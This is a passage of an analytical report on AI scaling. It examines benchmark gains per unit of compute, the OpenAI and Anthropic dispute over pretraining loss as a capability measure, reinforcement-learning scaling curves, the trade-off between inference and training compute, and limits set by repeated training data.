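A separate analysis by model size is weaker evidence against this than it first seems, because a model with few parameters can still use a lot of compute. Among models with 13 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable score on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose only from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage. By the 6ND formula, training a model with 13 billion parameters on as much text as Llama 3.1 405B would take 1.2e24 FLOP, about four times what GPT-3 used. The result is therefore evidence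 that small models can become very good at mathematics, but much weaker evidence that they can do so with little compute.

The study also compared models before and after later training. On MMLU-Pro, models straight from pretraining were already close to the ceiling. On mathematics and instruction-following they were well below it, and a model with more compute quite often scored lower than one with less. The best scores after later training rose more consistently with compute. Pretraining compute is therefore a better guide to how well a model can perform after later training than to how well it performs before. The fitted curves are not further evidence for this, because their formula, like Chinchilla's, assumes that more compute never makes performance worse.

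Leaked test questions could also raise scores without making models more capable. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by checking whether leading models released after the AIME 2025 mathematics competition did better on it than their results on an older test would predict. Those models scored slightly higher than predicted, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in the winter of 2024–25 that models trained with ten times the compute scored on average about 12 percentage points higher on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, and about 17 points higher on MATH Level 5. On that basis, doubling compute corresponds to gains of about 3.6 and 5.1 points, and adding 10% corresponds to gains of about 0.5 and 0.7 points. Half a point on GPQA Diamond is about one of its 198 questions.

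These are straight-line estimates for the steep part of an S-curve, so they cannot hold over many tenfold increases in compute. At this rate, a little over six such increases would take a model from 25% on GPQA Diamond, the score expected from guessing, to more than 100%. The estimates also compare different models, and those with more compute tend to be newer and use better methods, so the gain from compute alone could be smaller.

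### OpenAI's case for following the loss

Benchmarks become less useful over time, and a score from 2020 can rarely be compared with one from 2026. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI argued that the loss is a better guide to long-run progress, and published OpenAI's loss figures since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measures the loss on its own codebase, which its models do not train on.

Pachocki's evidence is that new abilities appeared as the loss fell. GPT-3.5, at a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of written reasoning, which later became the basis of reasoning models. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year before a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results. Pachocki expects new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

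These differences look small because the loss is an average over single tokens. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 37%. The probability is 40% at a loss of 0.91 and 47% at 0.76. The advantage compounds with each token, so over a passage of 100 tokens the model at 0.76 gives the actual text a probability more than three million times higher than GPT-4 does.

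In the sequence, new abilities appeared as loss fell, but this doesn't show that the lower loss produced them. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that nearly everything about the models was improving over the same period, so the jump in mathematics may have had other causes. Pachocki also grants that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A developer can use the curve to forecast the loss of its next model, but not what the extra compute will let that model do.

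Pachocki concedes that loss has four weaknesses as a measure. Developers use different test text and training data, so their losses are hard to compare. The loss does not correspond directly to any task that people care about. It also does not reflect improvements made outside pretraining, especially written reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. Finally, nobody knows how low the loss can go. As it nears that limit, progress will appear to slow, although according to Pachocki each small reduction will then bring a larger increase in intelligence.

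Because the floor is unknown, we can't calculate how much compute it would take to make the same progress with unchanged methods. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 lowers the total loss by 0.15. If the floor were 0.5, that would cut the reducible loss by 37%, which would take about 13 times as much compute, using the exponent from the refitted Chinchilla formula. If the floor were 0.7, the cut would be 71% and would take about 1,100 times as much. Both floors are hypothetical, and the exponent was fitted to different text, but the published losses are compatible with either floor.

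Models from different developers can be partly compared if they are tested on the same text and use the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Microsoft, which uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI, measured its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Longer tokens mean fewer but harder predictions, so changing the tokenizer changes the loss per token even if the model predicts the text no better. As thezvi notes, OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its chart may not correct for that.

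The shape of OpenAI's curve is also open to doubt. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend comes from how OpenAI measured the loss. The blogger doubts this but considers it possible because there was so little test text.

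OpenAI itself attributes the bend mostly to long-term investments in both research and compute, and its chart does not separate the two.

### Anthropic's counterexamples

Anthropic published its own losses in December. To set them against capability, it used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index relies on item response theory, a method that also serves to compare people who have sat different exams. The method gives every model a capability c, and every benchmark a difficulty d and a steepness k, and predicts the model's score on the benchmark as:

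predicted score = σ(k × (c − d))

This is the same S-curve as before, with capability in place of compute. A fitting program chooses all the values together so that the predictions match the known results as closely as possible. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the method can place a model on the scale using only some of the benchmarks, which matters because no model has been tested on all of them. An old model and a new one may have no useful test in common, but they can still be compared through models in between.

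Anthropic's version, the AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link those benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's own, according to the notes on *Epoch AI*.

*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives the fullest account of the figures. The table shows some of them. Each company measured loss on its own text, so losses can be compared only within a company.

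| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| **Anthropic** | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
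| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes loss as an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But scores rose by more than 10 points across the three Claude Sonnet models, even though their loss was almost the same. GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points in score but only 0.002 in loss. Reinforcement learning, which leaves the pretraining loss almost unchanged, accounts for much of the difference in scores. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound.

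The same table contains evidence for Pachocki's side. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had the heavy reinforcement learning that produced o1 and o3, so comparing them is a fairer test of pretraining. GPT-4.5 had the lower loss and scored 10 points higher, so it did benefit from predicting text better. Across Anthropic's three internal models, scores rose by 6.0 and then 4.5 points as the loss fell by 0.007 and then 0.006.

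Across the whole table, though, the same drop in loss does not always bring the same gain in score. From Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, the loss fell by 0.006 but the score rose by only 2 points. The internal model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored slightly worse, so lower loss does not guarantee a higher score, even among recent models from one company. Comparisons between the companies are even less reliable, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's in their public ones.

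Loss and ECI scores have also improved at different rates over time. According to thezvi, OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except in the larger GPT-4.5. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that within that period, from April 2024, the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast as before, and links the change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. In 2026 the loss began to fall much faster, but according to 机器之心, METR found that the ECI did not speed up to a similar degree.

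For someone deciding how much to spend on pretraining, the two disclosures are compatible. A model that predicts text better is usually more capable if later training is similar, but different later training can put the worse predictor ahead. The table cannot be converted into points per FLOP because neither company published the compute used for each model, although Anthropic says most of its 2026 models used less than 1e26 FLOP. The two companies were debating safety policy. Pachocki proposed using loss to set common limits on how far developers go before safeguards catch up, while Kaplan preferred a combination of measures.

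### Why no score has a natural unit

The order of ECI scores is meaningful, but the makers of the index had to choose where zero lies and how large a point is. In the ECI formula, adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every k. The number of points alone therefore doesn't show whether the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is large or the 2-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 is small.

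The spacing of the scale is also a choice. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the ECI with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not necessarily the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. In its example, a person's chance of beating someone on a mathematics test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%. The S-curve formula counts each rise as one unit, but the person did not necessarily gain the same amount of mathematical ability each time. By the same argument, the acceleration of 2024 could partly be a product of the scale, even though it appears in more than one measure.

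Percentages of correct answers have the same difficulty, though they seem more concrete. The same gain can accurately be described as small or large. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.1, the MMLU score rose by 3.8 points, a third of the rise from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But if 93% is the practical maximum, those 3.8 points closed more than half of the remaining gap.

Whether compute has diminishing returns depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If a score S rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute, as Altman's rule implies, each additional FLOP adds less than the one before. But if S is converted to 10^(S/10), the new score rises in direct proportion to compute, so returns do not diminish, even though it ranks every model in the same order. Benchmark results cannot show which of the two is the true scale of intelligence.

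It is safer to state returns in compute, time or money, which do have units. One can estimate how much more compute a developer would have needed to reach the same result without the change, rather than how many points the developer gained. The curves from Zhang and colleagues can be used for this by starting with a target score and reading off the pretraining compute that models have typically needed to reach it. Such an estimate would have stayed roughly valid from one period to the next for GPQA or MMLU-Pro, but it would soon have been out of date for competition mathematics, because newer models were reaching higher scores with the same compute.

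## What does compute buy after pretraining?

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, yet o3 is far more capable, largely because of what OpenAI did after pretraining. Compute at that stage goes into RL or into longer reasoning at inference. RL also teaches a model to make good use of long reasoning.

### How reinforcement learning uses compute

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models on mathematics problems with known answers by repeating three steps:

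1. The model generates attempts. It takes 48 problems at a time and writes 16 attempts at each, with up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 tokens for the solution.
2. A checking program scores each attempt, giving 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.
3. The training program updates the model, so that attempts like the better ones become more likely and attempts like the worse ones less likely.

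"Better" here means better than the average for the same problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average score is −0.5. Each correct attempt is 1.5 above the average and each wrong one is 0.5 below it, so a correct attempt has three times as much influence on the update as a wrong one. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every attempt scores the average and the model learns nothing from them, although generating them took as much compute. RL therefore needs problems that the model already solves sometimes but not always.

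Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six more. By that count, a token takes a third more arithmetic in RL than in pretraining, and generation accounts for only a quarter of RL's arithmetic. Yet in most of these experiments, 64 of the 80 chips only generated attempts. Chips sit idle more during generation because a model has to write its tokens one after another, whereas in pretraining it can process a whole passage at once. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5–20% of their top speed in RL and 15–35% in pretraining.

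The model also gets much less feedback per unit of compute in RL than in pretraining. Pretraining gives it feedback on every token it predicts, while in RL it may generate 14,000 tokens and learn only whether the attempt was right or wrong. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. But this information concerns the skill the developer wants, and because the model learns from its own attempts, it can find solutions that nobody has written down.

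### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) to find out how performance grows with RL compute. Most of their experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters. They kept 1,000 problems out of training and, every 100 steps, measured how often the model solved them. To these results they fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

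- R is the share of attempts that succeed after C GPU-hours of RL, and R₀ is the share at the start.
- A is the ceiling, the share that the model would approach with unlimited RL compute.
- M is the amount of compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve climbs.

The largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours. The team fitted the curve to the first half of the run, which gave a ceiling of 0.645 and a B of 1.70, and the second half followed that curve closely. A power law fitted to the same data would have given a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem.

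With B at 1.70, the model has made 50% of its total gain at the midpoint, 76% after one doubling of RL compute, 91% after two and 97% after three. At the midpoint, 10% more compute adds about 4% of the total gain. After three doublings, it adds 0.4%. The added gain never reaches zero on this curve, but it shrinks much faster than in pretraining, where each doubling still cuts the reducible loss by about 12%.

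Once a run is near its ceiling, the developer has to change something other than the amount of RL to improve the model much further. The team tested many method choices to see how they affect both the ceiling and how quickly a run approaches it.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Higher numerical precision in the model's last layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Newer loss function for the update | Much higher ceiling |
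| Longer attempts (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| More problems per update | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| Larger model | Much higher ceiling; it passed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute |
| Generating attempts continuously, with less idle time | Much faster, similar ceiling |
| Different ways of normalising the scores | Little effect |
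| More attempts per problem, but fewer problems | Little effect |

The division between ceiling and speed is less firm than the table suggests. When the team combined the best choices into one recipe and then reversed them one at a time, most versions reached nearly the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. Even the older loss function and the lower precision did little harm to the 8-billion-parameter model with the rest of the recipe in place. A change that raises the ceiling of a poor recipe can therefore do almost nothing for a good one.

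Some recipes could not use more compute. The team's starting method became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours because too many attempts ran over the length limit. Other methods looked better than their rivals in short runs but fell behind in long ones. Whether extra compute helps therefore depends on the recipe even more in RL than in pretraining.

### What later studies changed

A ceiling is hard to estimate before a run gets close to it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps and fitted both the S-curve and a straight line, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount. The two fitted almost equally well. When training continued to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute, a run on mathematics alone kept rising along the straight line, while a run on mathematics and code levelled off as the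 S-curve predicted. Forecasts were less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics. Meta has also reported straight-line gains for its Muse Spark model. The S-curve may therefore be right in principle but of little help in predicting when a particular run will stop improving.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on tasks outside their training. RL on mathematics consistently improved mathematics. On many other tasks, the same training data had opposite effects on a Qwen model and a Gemma model, so RL compute that improves one skill can make another worse.

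There was a similar trade-off within mathematics. After RL, models solved more problems at the first attempt, but often fewer when given 1,024 attempts. They had become more reliable at a narrower set of problems. But on BoxNet, a task it had almost always failed, the Qwen model improved on both measures, from 3.8% to 9.9% at the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts.

The gains from RL also depend on the pretraining before it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) studied this with small models that learned chess, first from records of human games and then through RL on puzzles. A lower pretraining loss predicted better results after RL, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster during RL. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics.

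From these results, the team calculated how best to divide a compute budget between pretraining and RL. The best share for RL rose with the budget, from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. These are tiny models playing chess, so the percentages may not carry over to frontier models. But RL probably depends on pretraining in frontier models too, since a model that never solves a problem has nothing to learn from its attempts. A developer that cuts pretraining compute therefore gets less from its RL.

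### Why the first gains were so cheap

An article by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind compares GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on MATH Level 5. The extra training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. Using 10% more compute for pretraining instead would have added about half a percentage point on GPQA Diamond, by Epoch's earlier estimate.

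OpenAI has not confirmed the shared base model or the amount of compute, and Epoch describes both as best guesses. The research firm SemiAnalysis likewise reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the GPT-4o base. RL compute is uncertain even for models whose developers publish more. Khatri and colleagues estimate that the RL for DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, while Epoch estimates 20%.

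The 29-point gain on GPQA Diamond also depends on extra computing when the model answers, because o1 writes much more reasoning than GPT-4o. Ord separated the effects of training and longer reasoning for an early reasoning model. At a fixed length of reasoning, RL improved results modestly. Most of the gain came from the model's new ability to use about 30 times as many tokens, and whoever runs the model pays for those tokens with every answer.

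Even so, the return to RL was high enough to change OpenAI's plans. Each earlier GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, which would have put GPT-5 at about 1e27 FLOP, according to Transformer. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about 6.6e25 FLOP, with a plausible range from 2e25 to 2e26, very likely less than GPT-4.5 used.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) supposes, for illustration, that OpenAI spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. Tripling the post-training spending would add 2% to the total cost and, with new reasoning methods, would improve the model at least as much as tripling the pretraining spending. Epoch estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. In this example, OpenAI could then match GPT-4.5 for about $22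 million, although the tenfold estimate comes from limited data and varies by benchmark.

Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time to apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, or to extend them until GPT-5 had used as much compute as GPT-4.5. RL on a larger model needs more chips for every experiment, and it needs many good tasks, which people have to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and the public had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023.

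GPT-5 is weak evidence that compute had stopped mattering to OpenAI, because the figures cover only the final training run. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI therefore probably used more compute to work out how to train GPT-5, even though the final run needed less.

### When RL becomes as large as pretraining

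At first, developers used so little compute for RL that ten times as much was still a small amount. As RL grows, each tenfold increase takes more compute. In the table, pretraining compute is fixed at 1.

| RL compute before | Total training compute before | Total after ten times the RL | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
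| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord suggests that the step from o1 to o3 was like the first row, a tenfold increase in RL for about 9% more training compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. This would be true even if each tenfold increase in RL brought the same improvement as before.

Ord also argues that the improvement from additional RL compute is small. In charts that OpenAI published with o1, using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score on the AIME mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in RL compute raised it only from 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times the compute. A later chart for o3 shows a similar slope. Ord estimates that an advance as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in RL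 compute.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds that a few points on charts with unnumbered compute axes are thin evidence for Ord's millionfold estimate. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of the cost. In Khatri's experiments, the best recipe climbed more than twice as steeply as an older method, and its fitted curve goes from 20% to 80% of the total gain with about five times the compute. That result comes from a small model tested on problems like those it trained on, so it can't replace Ord's figure for frontier models. But it shows that the slope depends on the method, so a millionfold estimate could change greatly with a different one.

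Several reports suggest that RL now uses as much compute as pretraining for at least some models. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 implied that the model used equal amounts for both, but Epoch treats this as an upper limit and estimates that Grok 4's RL used between 10% and 100% as much compute as its pretraining. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor used more compute on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than went into pretraining the base model. Signal to Noise's *4 AI Numbers that Surprised Me This Week*, a newsletter article from early 2026, says that 80% of frontier training compute is now used after pretraining. The last two reports are second-hand, and Cursor is not one of the largest developers.

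If these reports are right, the stage when RL could be scaled up with little compute is over. In 2025, RL compute was growing about tenfold every three to five months. Epoch expected that pace to last little more than another year, because RL would soon take up most of the training budget. RL may still be improving models, even if each further increase takes more compute. Capability scores kept rising through 2026, but that rise also reflects better pretraining and methods, so it doesn't show whether a tenfold increase in RL compute still adds as much as it did between o1 and o3.

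### Trading training for inference

A developer can also leave the model as it is and let it write more before it answers. To estimate how far this can replace training, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares the best results of models with different amounts of training compute. It estimates that models trained with a tenth of the compute needed about 25 times as many tokens (1.4 orders of magnitude more) to score 70% on GPQA Diamond.

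The token counts behind this estimate, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ by a factor of only 14. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of compute, because models with less training compute are usually smaller and use less compute per token. Both 14 and 25 fall within the range of 10 to 100 that Villalobos and Atkinson estimated earlier, so the exchange rate is best treated as rough.

The exchange also has limits. In every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher with the same number of tokens. Newer models can generally use more tokens before their scores level off, but a weak model still cannot reach every score by using more tokens.

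How well inference compute substitutes for training compute also varies by task. OpenAI released two open models on the same day, one trained with about nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model gained five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench. The larger model's advantage tended to be greater on harder benchmarks, so inference is a poorer substitute for training on the hardest tasks.

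Training a smaller model and using more inference compute can reduce total compute, depending on how often people use the model. Suppose a developer can train a large model with 1e26 FLOP or a small one with 1e25 FLOP, and the small one needs 25 times as much inference compute to give equally good answers. The large model has 200 billion active parameters and writes 5,000 tokens per answer. At two operations per parameter per token, each answer takes 2e15 FLOP from the large model and 5e16 FLOP from the small one.

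Choosing the small model saves 9e25 FLOP in training but uses an extra 4.8e16 FLOP per answer, so the saving is used up after about 1.9 billion answers. A research group that needs 100,000 answers a day would take 51 years to reach that total, so it should choose the small model. A company whose popular chatbot gives 100 million answers a day would reach it in 19 days, so it should choose the large one.

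The same calculation works for models of any size. At an exchange rate of 25, the small model is the better choice only if the large one would use less compute on answers over its lifetime than about 4% of what was used to train it. At a rate of 14, the limit is about 7%. According to Ord, frontier developers already spend more on running their models than on training them, so for their main products, extra training usually saves more compute than it uses, because each answer then needs less. Extra inference compute is the better choice for rare and valuable work, such as a hard research problem that only a few people need to solve.

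Epoch estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, took 43 million tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. But cheaper hardware makes large and small models alike cheaper to run, so it does not by itself change which is the better choice.

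### What the acceleration of 2024 says about the cause

If compute used after pretraining has had such high returns, overall progress should have sped up when developers began to use it heavily. Epoch looked for a change of pace in the best score on its capabilities index between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a single date to the scores of the 17 models that had set a new record. In the best fit, the top score rose by 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after that.

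The break seems too early for reasoning models to have caused it. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, after the end of the 90% interval for the break (March 2023 to August 2024). But the method can date the break too early, because it fits two lines that have to meet and so cannot represent a sudden jump. If reasoning models caused a jump in late 2024, the steeper line would have to start earlier to be high enough by the time they appeared.

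Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found signs of such a jump. It compared how well several kinds of curve predicted later results on four measures of capability. On three of the measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. These three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers and RL is easiest to apply. The fourth, WeirdML, gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, though it covers only about a year before reasoning models.

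This makes reasoning models the most likely explanation, but it doesn't show how much compute contributed, because heavier RL, longer reasoning and new training methods all arrived within the same few months. Larger training runs probably contributed little. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, while the largest runs by any developer were growing about fivefold a year.

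## When does a shortage of data limit the gain from more compute?

Under the scaling law for pretraining, more compute brings steady gains only if the developer has enough new text for each increase in scale. When the text runs out, the developer can still use extra compute to train a larger model or to train longer on the same text, and both help for a while. RL is similarly limited by the supply of tasks that a program can score reliably.

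### What happens when only the model grows

In the Chinchilla formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, a larger model reduces only the size term, A/N^α. If the number of tokens D stays the same, the data term, B/D^β, does too, and the loss cannot fall below E + B/D^β.

By the refitted formula, a compute-optimal model trained with 1e26 FLOP on 16 trillion tokens has a reducible loss of 0.063, of which about 0.031 comes from the data term. Using ten times the compute to train a larger model on the same text would lower the reducible loss to 0.045. With enough new text as well, it would fall to 0.042, so the shortage makes little difference at first. But without more text, no amount of compute can push the loss below 0.031, a level that a developer with enough text would reach with about 56 times the original compute. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues made a similar calculation for Epoch AI in *Will we run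 out of data?* (2024), using the original Chinchilla figures, and put the limit at up to about 100 times the original compute.

The formula probably overstates the gain, because it adds separate terms for model size and data. Videau and colleagues tried to correct this flaw. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) point out in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that, under such a formula, going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters would help as much with a single token of text as with a billion tokens. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, fit data-limited runs substantially better with a formula in which the benefit of size depends on the amount of text.

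### Training on the same text again

In 2022, Hernandez and colleagues found that repeating 0.1% of the training text 100 times made a model significantly worse. Muennighoff and colleagues repeated the whole training set. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 passes over the same text. In some experiments they held compute fixed, so models with less unique text made more passes over it. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion tokens.

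The team called differences of this size negligible, and they had no clear effect on benchmark scores. But by the refitted Chinchilla formula, offsetting a 0.5% difference in loss at that scale would take about 20% more compute.

To predict the loss after many passes, the team replaced the number of tokens in the formula with an effective number:

D' = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

- D' is the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as the repeated text.
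- U is the number of unique tokens.
- R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of passes.
- R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value. The fitted value is about 15.4.

The formula assumes that each repeat is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. Four passes over a body of text are then worth as much as 3.7 times that amount of fresh text, 16 passes as much as 10.6 times, and 40 passes as much as 15.2 times. No number of passes is worth more than 16.4 times. The formula treats excess parameters in the same way, with a constant of 5.3, so they lose value faster than repeated text does.

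Suppose a developer has 1 trillion tokens and cannot get more. It has trained a compute-optimal model on them, which by this team's figures has 51 billion parameters and takes about 3e23 FLOP to train. It then gets ten times as much compute. The table gives the reducible loss for several ways of using that compute.

| Use of the compute | Parameters | Passes | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 51 billion | 1 | 0.174 |
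| Larger model only | 510 billion | 1 | 0.136 |
| More passes only | 51 billion | 10 | 0.129 |
| Larger model and more passes | 161 billion | 3.2 | 0.120 |
| Larger model and fresh text (3.2 trillion tokens) | 161 billion | 1 | 0.116 |

If the developer uses a tenfold increase in compute to both enlarge the model and make more passes over the same text, it gets 94% of the improvement that fresh text would have brought. The figure falls to 77% for a second tenfold increase and 42% for a third. After the third increase, the reducible loss is 0.079, and under this formula it can never go below 0.078.

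### When more compute makes the model worse

Too much repetition can raise the loss, whereas that example assumes it merely stops helping. Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss rise in some runs with very many passes or parameters, and they left most of those runs out of the fit. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also reports that the loss eventually rose instead of levelling off. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), the damage from repetition grew faster than the number of repeats.

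Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters on repeated text for up to 16 passes and compared them with models trained on fresh text. On the second pass, a token was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh one. With up to 20 training tokens per parameter, repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after four or five passes. With 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten passes. The 2023 formula gives about 25.

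They then used their results to predict how best to train a model on a fixed 500 million tokens. The lowest predicted loss came from a model with 164 million parameters that made 5.3 passes over the text, which takes about 40 times as much compute as training a compute-optimal model for one pass. Using more compute than that raised the predicted loss, however it was divided between model size and passes. Claim A, that any extra compute improves a model, is therefore false for a developer who has reached that point.

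Chai and Xiong used small models and kept the rest of the training recipe the same. A developer short of text would change the recipe.

### How far better methods move the limit

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how low the loss could go with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They began with 200 million tokens of web text and standard settings. Training for too many passes over the text raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The likely cause was overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text at the expense of learning patterns that also hold in new text.

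The team reduced overfitting with weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero during training. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual strength. With that change, larger models were consistently better. The team also trained ensembles, in which several models are trained separately on the same text and their predictions are combined. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than the team predicted for a single model of any size. This may be because each model learns different patterns from the same text.

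The table shows the results for 200 million tokens. The saving is how many times as much text the standard method would need to reach the same loss.

| Method | Lowest loss with unlimited compute | Saving at that limit | Largest saving in an actual run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | – | – |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 times | 2.09 times |
| Weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 times | 3.75 times |

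The 3.75-fold saving came from five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. If each made 16 passes over the data, as the team's rule of thumb implies, training all five took about 1.3e20 FLOP. That is about 11,000 times as much as a single compute-optimal pass over 200 million tokens. A developer already using 1e26 FLOP to train a model could not increase its compute by a factor anywhere near 11,000, so it could use these methods only in part.

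The team tested its methods on up to 1.6 billion tokens, and its fitted curves suggest that the savings would persist with more text. But frontier models train on about 10,000 times that amount, so this is a long extrapolation.

An ensemble also takes a lot of compute to run, because every model in it has to process each token. Kim and colleagues therefore trained one small model on a mixture of the original text and text generated by an ensemble of eight models. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

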